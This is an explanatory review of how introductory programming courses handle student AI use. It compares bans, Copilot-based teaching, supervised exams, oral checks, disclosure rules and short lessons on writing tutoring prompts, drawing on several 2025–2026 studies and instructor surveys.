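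A ban's main weakness is that teachers cannot enforce it at home. *Comparing Alternative AI Syllabus Policies for Teaching Introductory Statistical Computing* (Bussberg, Doehler and colleagues, 2026) studied eight sections of a course at Elon University that was most students' first experience of coding. Four sections banned AI on coding assignments. In an anonymous survey, 15 of the 47 students who responded from those sections (32%) said they had used it anyway. About 90% of respondents knew their section's rule, so confusion about the rules explains little of this use.

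### Using AI from the first day

Supporters of this policy argue that students will use AI whatever the rules are, so a course should teach them to question its output before they form their own habits. With AI, beginners can also build larger programs that interest them.

The argument is strongest for students who will never take another programming course, since someone who wants to automate one tedious task may have little use for two semesters of loops. Ney's *Updated course uses AI to make computer science more accessible* describes a University of Oregon course revised partly for such students. Its designers chose tools that students can keep using afterwards, whatever subject they study.

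Vadaparty and colleagues provide the most detailed account of a course built on this policy. Students learned functions and how to work with Copilot in the first of ten weeks. Lecturers showed wrong answers from Copilot and asked the class to find the mistakes. The course spent less time on writing code from scratch and more on reading it, testing it and dividing large problems into parts. Students used Copilot on three open-ended projects, but the teachers encouraged them to do most of the homework without it.

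The course taught with AI from the first day, but its exams tested students mainly without it. On the final exam, 70% of the marks were for reading, testing and debugging code, 15% for writing code without Copilot, and 15% for using Copilot to solve one larger problem, such as analyzing a dataset. The Copilot section was worth less than 4% of the course mark, while exam questions without AI made up about half.

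### Exam results in the Copilot course

To find out whether students still learned the basics, Vadaparty and colleagues put seven questions from an older international study in the final exam. The questions asked students to work out what short pieces of code do. The class did about as well as the international average on most of them. It did 11% better on the one that asked students to explain the purpose of a loop in plain English, perhaps because they had practised describing programs to Copilot.

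This is encouraging evidence about reading code, but not about writing it, because none of the seven questions required students to write a program. The paper also compared the results with international averages, not with the scores of the university's earlier students, although its discussion describes the results as similar to "previous offerings" of a first course. If students at this university usually score above the international average, an average result would mean that they learned less than earlier classes.

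The paper does not report separate scores for the exam sections with and without Copilot. Even if it did, the gap between them would not measure Copilot's effect, because the sections contained different problems.

### Why some students felt that Copilot held them back

Vadaparty and colleagues asked students how they felt about working with Copilot. In the middle of the course, 15% of respondents wrote that it was hindering their learning, and 14% wrote this at the end. In each survey, about a quarter felt they relied on it too much. The question was open-ended, so these figures include only students who raised the problem themselves, and more might have agreed if asked directly. The drop from 15% to 14% means little, because 400 students answered the first survey and only 315 the second.

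The researchers found these worries puzzling in a course that taught students to use Copilot, and compared them to a student feeling over-reliant on a debugger. They suggest two explanations. Banning Copilot from most exams may have made it seem like a crutch. Some students did complain about the ban, including one who found it unfair to build a course around AI and then take it away for the exams. Students may also have thought that real programmers manage without such tools. In the survey, 43.8% believed professionals use them only rarely or sometimes.

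A simpler explanation is that some students were right, though the other two are also plausible. Copilot, unlike a debugger, can write the whole program for them. One student reported struggling to code without Copilot because it had done all the work. Another was doing well in the course but would not have felt confident coding alone.

The researchers could test these explanations by comparing the exam scores of students who felt held back with those of the other students. Low scores on the sections without Copilot would suggest that these students had judged themselves accurately. Average scores would better fit the idea that the exam rules or beliefs about professionals had made them feel guilty.

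### Allowing AI and testing without it

A New Zealand instructor interviewed by Lau and colleagues described a university rule that divides assessment into two lanes. Instructors set the AI rules for supervised work, but they cannot ban AI from unsupervised work. Teachers can enforce this rule without relying on a detector, and honest students lose nothing by following it.

*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a Python course with 217 students at an American university. Students could use AI on eight homework assignments and two projects if they disclosed what it had helped with, and they took two supervised exams without it. The course had one instructor and twelve teaching assistants, far fewer staff per student than weekly oral checks can require.

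The policy fails if students delegate their homework and discover only in the exam that they can't program. Six of the 13 instructors in Lau and colleagues' study had seen students do well on homework and badly under supervision. One of them had used supervised quizzes to discourage students from using AI, but they used it anyway and then did poorly. The instructor concluded that punishing students afterwards did little good.

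A short supervised test in the first few weeks would show students whether they can write a loop, while they still have time to practise. Since that would be its main purpose, the test need not count for much.

### A short lesson on asking for help

Teachers who allow AI often tell students to use it for learning, not for answers. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of teaching this in a first programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They randomly assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to one of the four and analyzed data from the 431 who completed every stage.

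The researchers scored students' prompts on six parts: the role the AI should play, the student's level, the context, the specific difficulty, what the AI should not provide, and how it should teach. A prompt such as "fix this" contains none of these. A student with the faulty averaging function might include all six by writing, "Act as a tutor for a beginner. My function below crashes on `[30, 45]` and I don't see why. Give me one hint at a time, and no corrected code."

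Students wrote prompts before the lesson, right after it and about six weeks later. The last test was an optional bonus question on paper in the supervised final exam.

| Version of the lesson | Median time | Prompt score before | Just after | Six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 0.9 min | 24% | 32% | 31% | 67.2% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3.1 min | 24% | 64% | 39% | 70.8% |
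| Choosing each part of a prompt from three options | 11.1 min | 24% | 69% | 40% | 69.1% |
| Choosing each part, then writing it and getting feedback | 36.9 min | 23% | 74% | 47% | 71.0% |

The longer versions clearly taught students more about writing such prompts, but much of the gain faded. Six weeks later, students who had taken the longest version scored 16 points higher than those who had read the reminder, a difference of about one of the six parts. The comics took three minutes and worked almost as well in the long run as the eleven-minute exercise, so they may be the best choice for a busy teacher.

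It is less certain that the two-sentence reminder had any effect. No group went without a lesson, so the rise from 24% to 31% could have come from the rest of the course or from a difference between the test questions.

Better prompts did not clearly improve learning. Final exam scores did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the true difference could be several points in either direction. Such a lesson can improve exam scores only if students write these prompts when their own homework is due, get replies that leave some of the work to them, and then do that work. The researchers tested only whether students could write a good prompt for a fictional classmate, and then compared exam scores. All four groups reported using AI for learning more than once a week on average, but students who had read only the reminder reported somewhat more use than those who had chosen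 prompt parts from options.

The instruction not to give the answer is the part of a prompt that best protects students' practice, but their gains on this part shrank considerably over the six weeks. A teacher could give students a ready-made prompt to paste in, but students would still have to resist asking for the solution when the hint was not enough.

### Supervised exams, oral explanations and disclosure

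In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, 68% of the 459 educators who answered a question about assessment had changed how they assess students because of AI. Of the 276 who described the changes, 56 mentioned more supervised or in-person exams, 36 mentioned oral assessment and 16 mentioned requiring disclosure. These figures don't measure whether the changes work.

Supervised exams are the most reliable way to find out what students can do without AI, but there is little evidence that they make students practise more. These exams reduce the advantage of students who can pay for better tools. However, they also make grades depend more on a few hours under pressure, and a short exam can't test whether someone can plan a large program. One educator in the survey called it "complete nonsense" to have students write code on paper just to keep AI out. Students can instead use lab computers without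 AI, as they did for part of the final in the Copilot course, but this requires enough machines and supervisors.

Teachers can check whether students understand the code they submit by asking them to explain it aloud. One of Lau and colleagues' interviewees moved most assignment credit to brief weekly meetings. Students demonstrate their program, explain how data moves through it and predict what small changes would do. For the averaging function, a marker might ask what happens with `[30, 45]`, or how the result for `[50, 80]` would change if `>=` became `>`. A student could memorize an AI-written explanation of the function, but preparing for every possible change would be harder.

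A second instructor who held similar meetings had the impression that they quickly revealed who was struggling and discouraged cheating, but did not measure either effect. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Sankaranarayanan's explanation gate, which required participants to explain AI code before they could use it and helped them repair AI code later. The weekly meetings differ because they take place after students have submitted their programs.

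The meetings need a lot of staff. The course recruited and trained more than 50 people to run them for about 300 students. Even at ten minutes per student, the meetings would take 50 hours a week. A teacher with fewer staff could question a random tenth of the class each week, which would take five hours, though nobody has shown that this would be enough to change how the other students work.

Oral marking also creates new fairness problems. Students who are less comfortable speaking English may understand their code and still explain it badly. Both instructors wrote detailed marking instructions for their staff, but none of the instructors interviewed reported formally checking that different markers gave the same marks. A course could let students answer partly in writing or by pointing to lines of code, which would test the same understanding with less spoken English.

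Requiring students to disclose AI use takes little staff time unless someone checks the statements. The four Elon sections that didn't ban AI required students to cite it, and half of the respondents in these sections said they had used AI, compared with 32% under the ban. The teachers did not assign the policies at random, and many students did not answer the survey, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in coding or enjoyment of it.

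The Elon comparison reports no test scores, so it cannot show which rule led to more learning. It also doesn't show how many of the students who used AI cited it. All four teachers now plan to ban AI in this course and do more of the coding assessment in class. Asking students to disclose their AI use is fair only if they lose no marks for disclosing it honestly.

### Measures that also address bias

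Supervised exams and oral explanations mainly address dependence. A student can explain every line of the scholarship function and see nothing wrong with its age rule. The marker would have to ask which applicants the function treats differently, and whether the task justifies the difference.

The same question could go into a supervised exam. Gordon and colleagues describe a paper exam in which students see code presented as an AI's suggestion and decide whether to accept it. If one of the programs contained an age rule, students would need both to read code and to recognize unfair treatment. No one appears to have tested such a question.

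A planning step could also address both problems. Two instructors in Lau and colleagues' study require students to write a design document before asking AI for any code. In a data project, this document could list the columns the program may use, with a reason for each. Students would practise designing the program themselves, and their request to the AI tool would already exclude age or gender where they are irrelevant. Students would still have to look for columns that reveal the same information indirectly.

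Removing names addresses unequal treatment but not dependence on AI. A teacher who uses AI to mark reports or assign project roles can first replace each name with a number, with little effort. A person should still check the results, because other cues can affect the model's output. Students can also delete their names from files before pasting them into a chat assistant, although the evidence so far suggests this would rarely change the code they get.

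Oral exams can't be anonymous, because the examiner sees and hears the student. A department that adopts them to reduce dependence on AI tools may therefore expose students to more human bias. It should compare each student group's oral exam marks with the same group's marks on anonymous written work.

### What stops teachers from acting

Lau and colleagues conducted their interviews and a survey of 169 computing instructors in mid-2025. They identified five barriers: uneven support from colleagues, unclear policies, a lack of proven methods, difficulty judging whether changes work, and too few resources. The survey did not use a random sample, so its percentages describe only the people who answered.

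Of these instructors, 81% considered themselves open to adopting AI, but only 28% thought their colleagues were. Few thought their colleagues were actively resisting it, which suggests the colleagues were more indifferent than opposed. Without a shared approach, students face different rules from course to course. One instructor had to keep reassuring students that using ChatGPT was not cheating in her class.

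*Silent on Code?* (2026) examined guidance at Canadian polytechnics and research universities and found no substantive rules on how to credit or assess AI-written code. Instructors have to decide for themselves how much help from an assistant built into the editor is acceptable. Among the educators in Gordon and colleagues' survey, the most common barrier to bringing AI into a course was a lack of examples of good practice, reported by 48%.

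Instructors also find it hard to tell whether a change has worked. They can't see what students type into ChatGPT, and even those who run their own tools may not have time to read the chats. One had hundreds of chat logs he could not analyze during the term. Another built a course chatbot, but students found commercial tools more helpful and used those instead.

Shortages of money and time most affect the expensive measures. Of the instructors surveyed, 53% said they lacked the resources to use AI effectively in their teaching. The figure was 62% at American institutions that serve many minority students and 43% at other institutions. Teaching loads were also heavier at the minority-serving institutions, where 70% of instructors taught at least three courses a term, compared with 54% at the others.

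All 13 interviewees had made substantial changes, but none taught more than two courses a term, and many had outside funding or large teaching teams. Weekly oral checks may therefore spread first among universities with the most staff. An instructor with six courses is more likely to manage a three-minute lesson on prompts and a short supervised test than weekly oral checks.
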